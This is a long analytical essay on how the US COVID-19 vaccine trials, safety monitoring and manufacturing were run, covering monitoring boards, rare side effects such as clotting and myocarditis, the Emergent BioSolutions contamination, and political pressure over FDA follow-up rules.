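When a virus is spreading fast, a company can also run a smaller trial. Janssen cut its planned trial from 60,000 participants to about 40,000 because infection rates were so high that it could still expect enough cases to measure efficacy. But with a third fewer participants, the trial was less likely to detect rare side effects. Pfizer instead enlarged its trial.

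Money can do little to shorten the wait for side effects. Enrolling more volunteers makes COVID-19 cases accumulate faster, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to observe each volunteer. Pfizer's Phase 3 volunteers began receiving injections on 27 July and had their second doses three weeks later, so even the first of them could not reach two months after the second dose until mid-October.

The FDA wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, so half the participants had to reach two months. The programme's help with trial sites was useful because faster recruitment could bring that date closer to October, the earliest possible month under the rule. Only a weaker rule could have brought it before October, so the two-month requirement became a political fight before the November election.

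A median also allows some people to have much less follow-up than others. In Janssen's trial the median was 58 days, and 55 percent of participants had at least eight weeks. People aged 60 or over with other illnesses had less, because Janssen recruited them later and more slowly. To protect volunteers, the company began with about 2,000 adults without conditions that raise the risk of severe COVID-19, and the monitoring board spent three days reviewing their safety before Janssen admitted people with such conditions. This was sensible, but it meant that some of the people who most needed the vaccine had the shortest follow-up.

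### Who could see the results early

In trials like these, the company and the investigators do not know which participants received the vaccine. A data and safety monitoring board, made up of outside experts who do have this information, reviews results by group while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it.

One board oversaw the Moderna, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Novavax trials, and Pfizer had a separate one. Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, who were members or staff of the shared board, describe it in *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*. It had 11 members from four countries, none with financial ties to a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Members could receive $200 a meeting, and by the spring of 2021 they had met more than 25 times, sometimes at weekends.

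Company representatives began the meetings by presenting combined figures on recruitment and data quality, with no breakdown by group. They left before separate statisticians showed the board the results for vaccine and placebo, so the company did not see this sensitive data. The board then gave its recommendations to a three-person oversight group made up of a company representative and two career officials, one from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and one from BARDA.

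The board also limited how often anyone could check whether a vaccine had succeeded. Frequent checks are risky because a useless vaccine will sometimes look good for a while by chance. If investigators check five times at even intervals and accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive each time, the overall chance of a false positive is about 14 percent. Investigators can correct for this, as Pfizer did by raising the threshold for its final analysis because it had already looked once.

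Some companies in the programme first proposed to check their results continuously, starting after only a few cases. Joffe and colleagues say these plans were statistically valid, but the board recommended one or two checks at fixed numbers of cases. It wanted every vaccine to meet a similar standard that the public could understand. The board probably gave up a little speed to build trust.

On safety, the board particularly worried that a vaccine might make COVID-19 worse. In the 1960s, a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common childhood infection, had made that disease worse. The trial protocols therefore required frequent comparisons of severe cases in the vaccine and placebo groups.

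Pfizer's protocol required the trial to stop if severe cases were split so unfavourably to the vaccine that chance alone would produce a split at least as bad no more than 5 percent of the time. If a vaccine makes no difference, each severe case is equally likely to fall in either group. The probability that four severe cases would all fall in the vaccine group is then one in 16, or about 6 percent, which was enough for an alert. A fifth case in that group would lower the probability to one in 32, or about 3 percent, and stop the trial. In the actual trial, only one of the ten severe cases after the first dose was in the vaccine group.

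The board's independence had limits. It could only advise, and its chair needed the company's permission to discuss safety with the FDA. Joffe and colleagues write that they met no interference in "perhaps the most politicized trials in history", but they are judging their own work. The board's response to AstraZeneca in March 2021 is better evidence of its independence. After AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79 percent from its American trial, the board objected that the company might have used outdated data. The government published the objection, and within days AstraZeneca lowered its figure to 76 percent.

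### The pauses of autumn 2020

Two of the programme's trials were paused, each because a single participant fell ill. AstraZeneca halted its trials worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British volunteer developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The British trial restarted on 12 September. The American trial had only just begun when it was halted, and the FDA did not let it resume until 23 October, almost seven weeks after the pause began.

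Janssen announced a pause on 12 October and said on 23 October that it was preparing to resume. Joffe and colleagues report that the participant had received the vaccine and developed a blood clot in a vein that drains the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. The board reviewed the case and supported restarting. No similar case occurred in the rest of the trial, but more appeared once the public began receiving the vaccine. The decision looks worse in hindsight, but one case among more than 20,000 vaccinated people could easily have been a coincidence.

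In early September, Moderna said it would slow recruitment for its trial so that it could enrol more people from racial and ethnic minorities, whom the epidemic had hit hardest. The monitoring board had asked companies to set recruitment goals that matched each group's share of the American population. Some companies stopped enrolling people from groups that already had enough participants.

This may have kept Moderna from finishing first, but its trial schedule could also explain the delay. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, compared with three for Pfizer, and waited a week longer than Pfizer after the second dose before counting cases. These differences added two weeks to Moderna's schedule, and the FDA authorised its vaccine only one week after Pfizer's.

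The pauses are good evidence that the safety system worked under pressure, since nobody could know in September 2020 how long AstraZeneca would have to wait. They were also easier to accept because the programme was backing several vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna continued their trials while AstraZeneca waited, and the first American vaccinations were not delayed. A government with only one candidate would have had much more reason to press for an early restart.

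### What the companies shortened

GAO found that vaccine development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations". Most of the adaptations came before Phase 3. At least half of the six companies had not completed certain animal studies of safety and efficacy when they began Phase 1. They relied on data from other vaccines on the same platform, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. Some of these animal studies were still going on in January 2021, when the vaccines were already in late-stage trials.

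All six companies still tested whether their vaccines produced an immune response in animals, and all six exposed vaccinated animals to the coronavirus. But some of the laboratory work did not follow good laboratory practice, the federal rules for ensuring the quality of preclinical data. One company told GAO that it lacked the resources to run efficacy studies to that standard at the level of biological containment the virus required.

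The human trials overlapped too. Every company that had started Phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing Phase 1. But a Phase 1 trial keeps following its participants long after it produces its first results, and all six companies collected initial data on safety and immune response from a small group before moving to a large one.

Overlapping the stages mainly moved risk onto the volunteers. If a vaccine had a danger that an unfinished animal study would have revealed, trial participants might have been the first to discover it. The public was better protected because tens of thousands of volunteers had already taken each vaccine by the time it was released. A large human trial is also a much better guide to human side effects than a study in mice or monkeys, so the late or missing animal data probably made little difference to the public once Phase 3 had finished.

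Relying on data from earlier vaccines is easier to defend for some products than for others. Such data can show how people tolerate a carrier virus or a fat droplet, but not how the immune system will respond to a new target, and it was this response that raised the worry that a vaccine might make COVID-19 worse. The companies therefore still needed animal and human data on each new vaccine, and the earlier data could replace only part of the usual work.

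GAO's report is good evidence of which steps the vaccine companies took and in what order, but it is not an independent check on how well they carried them out. Its auditors assessed each vaccine against a nine-level HHS scale of technical readiness, using questionnaires and interviews with the companies. For four of the six vaccines, they relied at least partly on testimony that they could not fully verify from documents. They also did not assess whether development had met the legal criteria for authorization or a licence.

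### People the trials left out

The initial Phase 3 trials enrolled mostly healthy adults. GAO reviewed four of the trial plans and found that they generally excluded children, pregnant women and people with certain other conditions or unstable ones. The Pfizer and Moderna trials also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Such exclusions are common in early Phase 3 trials and protect people who may be at higher risk, but they leave the regulator with little evidence about those people.

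Children had to wait for trials of their own, but pregnant women did not. Pfizer began enrolling 12- to 15-year-olds in October 2020 and gave about 2,260 of them vaccine or placebo. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that pregnant women in a group recommended for vaccination could choose to have it, and suggested that those with questions talk to a doctor. This was defensible during an epidemic, but some women had to decide without the kind of trial evidence available to most other adults.

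The trials did include older people. In the main safety group of Pfizer's trial, 42 percent of participants were over 55, and 21 percent had at least one other medical condition. In Janssen's, a third were 60 or over, and about 41 percent had another condition. The trials did fairly well at meeting Lurie's demand for evidence in the people at greatest risk from COVID-19.

### What happened to the placebo groups

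The trials continued after authorization, but they soon lost their comparison groups. From December 2020, Pfizer let participants find out which injection they had received once they became eligible for vaccination, and offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, a review of the science behind these vaccines, points out that vaccinating the placebo groups made a long-term double-blind study impossible.

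By 13 March 2021, 55 percent of the vaccine group in Pfizer's trial had at least six months of follow-up after the second dose, including time after participants learned what they had received. Only 8 percent of the vaccine group and 6 percent of the placebo group had six months of blinded follow-up. Pfizer could still look for illnesses in vaccinated people, but it had lost most of its ability to compare them with similar unvaccinated people over a longer period.

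Withholding a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy from the placebo groups during a deadly winter would have been hard to justify, since those volunteers had taken a risk for everyone else. Novavax later used a compromise in which the company gives the vaccine to the placebo group and a placebo to the vaccine group, without telling anyone which order they received them in. Everyone ends up vaccinated and the trial stays blind, so investigators can still compare early with late vaccination, but they no longer have a long-term unvaccinated group.

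### Were the trials too thin?

In October 2020, before any results appeared, Peter Doshi, an editor at the medical journal The BMJ, argued that the trials were not designed to show whether vaccines prevented hospital admissions, deaths or transmission of the virus. Under Pfizer's definition, a person with a cough and a positive test counted as a case. A vaccine could therefore have passed by preventing mild illness alone.

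Severe illness is much rarer than symptomatic illness in general, which makes it harder to use as a trial's main measure. Pfizer's trial had only ten severe cases after the first dose among more than 43,000 people. At that rate, collecting 150 severe cases would have required a trial about 15 times as large, with some 650,000 participants, or about 15 times as long. Using symptomatic illness as the main measure made a trial possible within months. This was a reasonable choice, but it depended on the assumption that a vaccine that prevented ordinary cases would also prevent the worst ones.

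That assumption turned out to be right. Nine of the ten severe cases in Pfizer's trial and all 30 in Moderna's were in the placebo groups. In Janssen's trial, efficacy from day 28 was 85 percent against severe illness, compared with 66 percent against moderate and severe illness together. All five COVID-19 deaths in that trial were in the placebo group. These numbers are small, especially Pfizer's, but all three trials indicated protection against severe illness.

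The critics had a stronger case about transmission. The NHS's *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*, which summarises a medical journal's editorial on Moderna's trial, says that the trial was too small to show whether the vaccine prevented asymptomatic infection. People without symptoms can spread the virus, so governments began vaccinating without knowing how much vaccination would slow the epidemic. They had good reason to be careful about what they promised, but the uncertainty did not justify withholding a vaccine that protected the people who took it.

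The trials also did not show how best to use a limited supply. Almost all participants received two doses on schedule, so the FDA said in January 2021 that it could not judge how well or how long a single dose protected people. If one dose had worked nearly as well, officials could have protected almost twice as many people that winter. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy was about 92 percent between 11 days after the first dose and the second dose, but that period lasted only about ten days.

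The other complaint about thin evidence was that the follow-up was too short. Two months could not show whether protection would last, and in Pfizer's six-month analysis it had already begun to fade. Efficacy was 96 percent in the first two months after the second dose, 90 percent over the next two, and 84 percent after that. Overall it was 91 percent, based on 77 cases in the vaccine group and 850 in the placebo group.

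The longer follow-up was much more encouraging about safety. Among about 12,000 people followed for six months after their second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, the company found no new safety concerns, though a group that size is too small to reveal very rare harms. During the blinded period, 15 people died in the vaccine group and 14 in the placebo group, and the investigators attributed none of the deaths to the vaccine. For Pfizer's vaccine at least, waiting another four months would mainly have shown the FDA that protection faded, while leaving people unvaccinated through the winter.

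### Were the trials too slow?

Other critics thought the trials took too long because investigators had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus naturally. In a human challenge trial, investigators vaccinate some volunteers, give others a placebo and then deliberately expose them all to it. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for COVID-19 vaccines, and thousands of people later offered to take part.

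Challenge trials are attractive because they can be small and fast. Suppose one has 50 people in each group, and 30 in the placebo group and 12 in the vaccine group become ill. The vaccine's estimated efficacy would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 77 percent. This trial of only 100 people would have just met the FDA's numerical standard for efficacy, perhaps within weeks of exposure.

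The main ethical objection was that doctors had no reliable cure for anyone who became seriously ill. Supporters replied that healthy young adults faced a low risk, comparable to that of donating a kidney, and that informed people should be free to accept it. They could also point to the thousands of people dying during the wait. I don't think the risk to volunteers alone easily answers that argument, since ordinary trials also depended on people in the placebo group becoming ill.

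The practical objections are stronger. Investigators first have to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that infects people reliably without making them too ill. The first such study of COVID-19, which did not test a vaccine, exposed its first volunteers in Britain in March 2021, about three months after Americans began to receive vaccines. Of the 34 people in the analysis, 18 became infected and none fell seriously ill. Supporters can fairly answer that the study was late because governments hesitated, and that preparing in early 2020 would have made it useful sooner.

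Eyal and his colleagues accepted that even an early challenge trial would not remove the need for a larger safety study. Fifty vaccinated people are too few to reveal much about safety, and healthy young volunteers are a poor guide to how a vaccine will work in an 80-year-old. The larger study would have needed its own follow-up, which in 2020 took at least as long as the wait for enough cases to measure efficacy. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November but did not apply for authorization until 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data.

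Under the FDA's rules, a challenge trial would have saved Pfizer little or no time unless it had also led the company to start its large safety study earlier. Releasing vaccines by September 2020 would have required accepting less follow-up, at least for people at high risk from the virus. Challenge trials would save more time in a slower epidemic. At the lower infection rate in the earlier example, an ordinary trial needs more than 14 months to collect its cases, and deliberate infection could save most of a year.

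## What did the trials miss, and where did speed do harm?

The trials gave good evidence about common side effects but very little about harms that affect a few people in a million. Three such harms became clear once the public began receiving the vaccines: severe allergic reactions, a dangerous clotting disorder and inflammation of the heart muscle. Slower trials of the same size would probably have missed them too. Speed did more damage in manufacturing, where one Baltimore factory wasted the equivalent of more than 500 million doses.

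### The rule of three

Suppose a vaccine harms each recipient with probability p. The chance that none of n people suffers the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if no case appears among n people, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

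The main safety group in Pfizer's trial included roughly 19,000 vaccinated people. A harm that none of them suffered could still affect as many as 1 person in 6,300, or about 32,000 people in a country that vaccinated 200 million. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, warns that using this calculation to state how common a side effect is can make an effect nobody saw in the trials look more frequent than it is.

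The rule also applies to groups within a trial, but the ceiling is higher because each group has fewer people. About 2,260 children aged 12 to 15 took part in Pfizer's trial. If half received the vaccine and half of those were boys, about 565 boys were vaccinated. With no cases among them, the trial could exclude only harms that affect more than about 1 boy in 190.

### Three rare harms

Anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, appeared within days of the first vaccinations. *Allergic Reactions Including Anaphylaxis After Receipt of the First Dose* (2021), a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA, gives the first American figures. In the first ten days of vaccination, doctors reported 21 cases among 1,893,360 people who had received a first dose of Pfizer's vaccine. That is 11.1 cases per million doses, compared with 1.3 per million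 for influenza vaccines, according to Healio's *Cases of anaphylaxis rare among first 1.9 million COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021). The early rate for Moderna's vaccine was 2.5 per million.

At a rate of 11.1 anaphylaxis cases per million doses, there was about a one in five chance that Pfizer's trial would include even one case among its roughly 21,700 vaccinated participants. The chance was actually lower because the trial excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. But 71 percent of the early cases began within 15 minutes, so clinics could catch most of them by asking people to wait after the injection.

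The clotting disorder, thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (blood clots with a low platelet count), was rarer and much more dangerous. The FDA memorandum *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) reports 60 confirmed cases after the Janssen vaccine by March 2022, nine of them fatal. The rates were 3.23 cases and 0.48 deaths per million doses. Women aged 30 to 49 had the highest rate of cases, about 8 per million.

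A harm that affects 3 people in a million has about a 6 percent chance of appearing at least once among the 21,895 people who received the vaccine in Janssen's trial. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the company would have had to vaccinate about a million people, or enrol two million in total with a placebo group of equal size.

The trial did include one case, in the man whose illness led to the pause of October 2020. Other kinds of clot were also more common in the vaccine group. Six people in that group had clots in deep veins, compared with two in the placebo group, and four had clots in the lungs, compared with one. If the vaccine made no difference, six or more of the eight deep-vein cases would still fall in the vaccine group by chance about 14 percent of the time.

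Ringing in the ears looked more suspicious, with six cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce that split less than 2 percent of the time. But anyone who compares dozens of conditions will find a few lopsided splits, and the FDA could not tell from the trial data whether the vaccine had caused any of these events. So even when a rare harm occurs during a trial, investigators may be unable to recognise it.

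Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, occurs after mRNA vaccination mainly in adolescent boys and young men. The FDA's 2025 revision of the vaccine labels gives about 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart, per million doses in males aged 12 to 24, and about 8 per million in everyone between six months and 64 years old. At 27 per million, the chance of even one case among those 565 boys in Pfizer's trial was about 1.5 percent. The illness is usually milder than the clotting disorder. Farizo and colleagues note that a December 2021 review had confirmed no deaths from it among the fully reviewed reports.

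The trials followed most participants long enough to see all three harms but enrolled too few people to detect them, so longer follow-up would not have helped much. Most anaphylaxis begins within minutes, and myocarditis usually appears within a week of the injection. In the first 15 clotting cases after authorization, symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination. An ordinary Phase 3 trial is much smaller and would have had even less chance of finding these harms.

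### How monitoring found them

The United States relied on three main systems to watch for harm after authorization. The oldest is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone, even if they don't know whether a vaccine caused the illness. Under the emergency authorizations, clinics had to report serious events. VAERS is good at detecting unusual illnesses nationwide, but it depends on people choosing to report and has no unvaccinated group for comparison.

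The Vaccine Safety Datalink fills part of that gap. It uses electronic records from large health-care organisations, so CDC scientists know how many people received a vaccine and can compare how often they fall ill with how often similar people do. The comparison matters most for a condition like myocarditis, which also has other causes. The third system, v-safe, was new. It sent vaccinated people text messages and surveys about their health, and staff phoned those who reported something serious.

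| Harm | Reported rate | From first public use to official action |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 11.1 per million first doses (Pfizer); 2.5 per million doses (Moderna) | CDC and FDA published Pfizer's rate after about three weeks |
| Clotting with low platelets | 3.23 per million doses (Janssen) | Pause after six weeks |
| Myocarditis or pericarditis | About 27 per million doses in males aged 12–24 (mRNA vaccines) | FDA warning after about six months |

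The myocarditis warning took longest partly because young men were among the last to be vaccinated. Israel's health ministry was examining cases by late April 2021, and the FDA added its warning in late June, about two months after that early signal. Reports from abroad also helped the agencies recognise the clotting disorder. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* that doctors in Europe had described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which also used a viral vector.

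### The pause of April 2021

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended that clinics stop using the Janssen vaccine, after six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, all in patients with low platelets. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases of clots with low platelets by 21 April, among almost 8 million doses. Three of the patients had died.

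The pause gave the agencies time to tell doctors how to recognize and treat the clots. Doctors often give heparin for blood clots, but it might make these patients worse. The agencies lifted the pause after ten days, once the CDC's outside advisers voted 10 to 4 to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for women under 50.

The advisers relied on a CDC estimate of what a million doses would do over a month in each group:

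| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

The case for vaccination was overwhelming for people over 50, but the balance of benefit and risk was much closer for younger women. About 15 percent of clotting cases were fatal, so seven cases would mean about one death, compared with six deaths prevented.

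This estimate compared the Janssen vaccine with no vaccine. A younger woman who could get an mRNA vaccine the following week had a better option, so the dissenters had a strong case where mRNA vaccines were easy to get. But many local programmes were using the single-dose vaccine for homeless and homebound people who were hard to reach twice. The CDC also estimated that resuming vaccination only for people over 50, rather than for all adults, would avoid 24 clotting cases over six months but lead to about 530 to 1,180 more COVID-19 deaths.

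The pause badly damaged the vaccine's reputation. The share of people willing to take it fell from 49 percent to 19 percent within days. The effect on vaccination in general is less clear. One survey found that about half of unvaccinated people had become less likely to accept any COVID-19 vaccine, but another poll found that overall willingness had risen. *COVID-19 vaccines*, a critical history of vaccine policy, also describes memes that played down the danger by comparing the clots with those caused by contraceptive pills.

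Later data suggest that the agencies were right to take six reports seriously. According to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, the CDC's updated advice of December 2021, 39 of the 54 cases confirmed by then were in people vaccinated before the pause. When the agencies acted, they knew about only a small fraction of the cases that would emerge among people already vaccinated. The fast rollout exposed millions of people before anyone recognised the danger, although a slower one would also have taken longer to produce enough cases to notice.

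In December 2021 the CDC's advisers unanimously preferred the mRNA vaccines to the Janssen vaccine. The FDA restricted the Janssen authorization in May 2022, mainly to adults who could not or would not take another vaccine. It had concluded that for everyone else the risks now outweighed the benefits, partly because safer vaccines were widely available.

The full restriction came more than a year after the pause. Still, vaccine safety depended on monitoring and the power to withdraw a vaccine, as well as on the trials. Without monitoring, doctors would have seen only scattered cases of a strange illness. If the agencies had lacked the power to withdraw a vaccine, they could only have issued warnings.

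### Contamination at Emergent BioSolutions

The most serious manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions, which made the active ingredient for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines under contract at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report for the Democratic chairs of two House panels, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the Committee on Oversight and Reform.

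Federal officials knew about problems at Bayview before they placed the $628 million order in May 2020. On 1 April, BARDA had found "substantial evidence" that the plant did not meet federal manufacturing standards. That month, FDA inspectors found that workers lacked training and the plant did not properly separate areas to prevent contamination and mix-ups. On 11 June, the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production.

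Emergent's own managers were worried too. Sean Kirk, who ran manufacturing, told a colleague in June that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement" for the company's quality systems, and that he had been warning senior executives about them for a few years. A month later he assured AstraZeneca that he was confident in the plant. In July, Emergent signed contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca, and HHS added $30 million to its own contract with the company. Commercial production began late that month, before Emergent had fixed all the problems.

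Microbes contaminated seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in October and November. A team sent by AstraZeneca partly blamed poor cleaning. The company's chief microbiologist saw one worker without a hairnet and another sitting on the floor. In December, contamination and equipment failure led to the loss of about 30 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

The FDA visited again in February 2021. About an hour before the inspectors' tour, Emergent employees removed bright yellow tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant wrote that, as they understood it, the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

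The plant became known for contaminating Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with AstraZeneca's. On 5 March Johnson & Johnson detected an abnormal result in a batch made in February, and further tests revealed the contamination. A Johnson & Johnson representative blamed Emergent's staff for failing to decontaminate and dispose of waste properly. Emergent did not tell HHS until 26 March. The government moved AstraZeneca's production out of the plant and halted production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine there in April.

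By May 2022, Emergent had lost about 390 million doses. Quality failures before the halt ruined about 240 million, another 60 million expired in quarantine, and 90 million more failed after Emergent restarted production in August 2021. The House panels' August 2022 update, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), added 135 million, bringing the total above 525 million. Much of the lost vaccine was bulk ingredient that had not yet gone into vials.

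No contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. Testing caught the March contamination, and the FDA eventually cleared about 180 million other doses from the plant. HHS's distinction between financial risk and product risk therefore held, but only because of checks late in the process. HHS ended the contract in November 2021 after paying Emergent $330 million.

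### Was haste to blame?

The government used Bayview largely because it needed large plants immediately, few were available, and waiting for Emergent to fix its problems would have delayed production. Officials also placed two viral-vector vaccines in the same plant, so one could contaminate the other. Emergent then had to recruit quickly, and told HHS that most of its temporary workers had little or no experience making medicines.

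But poor supervision was probably the larger cause. The plant's problems predated the pandemic, and federal officials had almost a year of warnings before the cross-contamination. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official responsible for emergency preparedness, told investigators that nobody had informed him of the April 2020 findings before the contract, or of several later audits. Peter Marks, who led the FDA's vaccine centre, said "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience meant it could make the vaccines well.

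Emergent's failures after it restarted production are the best evidence that haste alone was not to blame. The company had stopped for months to fix its problems, and American vaccine supply was no longer desperately short. Yet none of the 15 batches it made between August 2021 and February 2022 were usable. The FDA had raised five further concerns in July 2021 but did not object to the restart, and by May 2022 it had not inspected the plant again. The House report criticizes the Trump administration more than the Biden administration, but this later failure occurred under President Biden.

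The government's contract with Emergent may have made things worse. It provided monthly payments for keeping capacity available, and Emergent kept asking for them while production was halted. Paying mainly for usable doses would have given the company more reason to clean the plant. The government could also have started work at Bayview early but made each further payment depend on passing an inspection. This would have caused some delay, but so did the rejected batches.

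### Vaccine disputes since 2025

The mRNA technology behind the programme's greatest success has since lost much of its federal support. On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that it would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects under BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, and that President Trump had once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle". A few contracts near completion could continue, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA within the department.

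Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, said the data showed that the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". His department said it would favour platforms with stronger safety records, such as whole-virus vaccines. Its announcement gave no figures for the effectiveness or safety of either kind of vaccine.

Kennedy's claim about effectiveness has some basis for COVID-19, since protection against infection fades and the virus changes. But the original trials found strong protection against illness, including severe illness, and a vaccine that allows some later infections can still keep people out of hospital. A changing virus is also a reason to want vaccines that manufacturers can update quickly, and quick updating is one of the main advantages of mRNA.

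The claim about influenza has held up less well. *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026) reports that Moderna's influenza vaccine was about 27 percent more effective than standard vaccines in a trial of more than 40,000 people aged 50 or over. Moderna ran the trial, but the FDA's independent advisers unanimously judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA had initially refused to review the vaccine but reversed that decision about two weeks later. It approved the vaccine on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the cancellations, but Moderna must still confirm the benefit for people aged 65 or over in further trials.

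Independent evidence on safety also gives little support for abandoning mRNA technology. *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease research centre, reports that a recent review found substantial benefits and few serious side effects. mRNA vaccines do carry a risk of myocarditis, but the clotting disorder that led the FDA to restrict a vaccine came from viral-vector vaccines, and Farizo and colleagues found no link with mRNA vaccines. Scientists interviewed by Rosen in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* said the officials' concerns about safety and efficacy were factually wrong. In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes 500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*, Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision to cut funding "just wrong" and said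 it could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic.

Critics have a stronger argument about who should receive the vaccines. A healthy young man has a higher risk of myocarditis than most people and less to gain from another dose than someone of 75. The FDA now limits use in roughly this way, and in August 2026 it approved updated COVID-19 vaccines for people aged 65 or over and for younger people at high risk of severe illness (Moderna, 2026). A person could reasonably support that limit and still oppose ending mRNA vaccine research, because these vaccines may be needed against a virus that is more dangerous to the young.

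The dispute has also weakened the system for responding to rare harms. In 2021 the CDC's vaccine advisory committee held two emergency meetings within ten days to consider the Janssen clotting cases. Kennedy later replaced every member of the committee, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled that he had not followed the legal procedures. By early August the committee had not met again, though it had a meeting scheduled for October.

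## Why was no vaccine authorised before its trial was finished?

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. White House officials spent weeks resisting a safety requirement that made that impossible, but gave way in October. By then the FDA had told companies how much follow-up it expected, the companies had publicly promised to wait for Phase 3 results, and the press would have noticed if anyone had relaxed the requirement. When the FDA authorised the first two vaccines in December, both trials had recorded more than the number of Covid-19 cases they needed, though the companies continued to follow the volunteers.

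These protections were mostly political. The law would have allowed Trump's appointees to overrule the FDA's scientists.

### Who could say yes, and who could say no

The statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who in 2020 was Alex Azar, authorise an unlicensed product. The secretary delegates this power to the FDA commissioner, who was then Stephen Hahn. Both men were political appointees. Peter Marks, the career official who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, led the scientific review. In August, KFF Health News' *Where 'The Buck' Will Stop On FDA's Vaccine Review* (2020) described Marks as the person likely to make the decision, and Advisory Board (2020) quoted Hahn's promise that Marks and his team would "call the balls and strikes".

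| Who | Power over a new vaccine |
|---|---|
| The company | Chooses whether and when to apply |
| Marks's centre at the FDA | Reviews the data and makes a recommendation |
| The FDA's advisory committee | Votes in public, but the FDA need not follow the vote |
| The FDA commissioner | Issues or refuses the authorization |
| The HHS secretary | Can overrule the commissioner |
| The president | Can dismiss the secretary and the commissioner |
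| The Department of Defense | Buys and moves supplies, with no say over authorization |

A president who wanted a new vaccine authorised early needed the manufacturer's cooperation as well as the FDA's, because only the manufacturer had the trial data and production records that the FDA needed. By contrast, HHS could itself request an authorisation for hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, and did so in March 2020.

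### The fight over two months of follow-up

On 6 August, Trump said he wanted a vaccine approved "right around" Election Day, according to Talking Points Memo's *Top Vaccine Official Says He’ll Resign If FDA Caves To Political Pressure*. He later told supporters that one might come "before a special date". The best account of what followed inside the government is an August 2022 report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Democrats ran the panel, and PBS noted that much of its information came from an interview with Hahn, who had a reputation to defend. But Hahn was Trump's appointee, and emails and text messages from the time support much of his account.

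Hahn told the investigators that the FDA chose a median of two months' follow-up in the summer, after reviewing the medical literature and its own experience of when side effects appear. FDA staff informally told companies about the requirement while the companies were designing their trials. The agency then wrote formal guidance and sent it to HHS and the White House in September. By then, three companies had started Phase 3 trials in the United States, all with two-dose vaccines, and it was increasingly clear that none could meet the requirement before the election.

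FDA staff expected quick approval of the draft guidance. Text messages show that they sent it to Paul Mango, an HHS official, on 21 September and hoped to publish it two days later. Instead, Azar, Mango and Azar's chief of staff, none of them doctors, held several meetings and calls with the FDA about the timeline and the scientific reasons for the requirement. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, was among those who objected to the 60 days. Hahn refused to change the text, arguing that the press would report any change and the public would then trust the vaccines less. On the evening of 23 September, Trump told reporters that the guidance sounded like "a political move" and that the White House might not approve it.

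The White House could hold up a formal guidance document, but the FDA also had to publish briefing papers for its advisory committee, and Marks used these to get around the block. On 29 September, he circulated a draft with an appendix summarising the advice the FDA had already given companies. The appendix described the two-month requirement in the same words as the blocked guidance.

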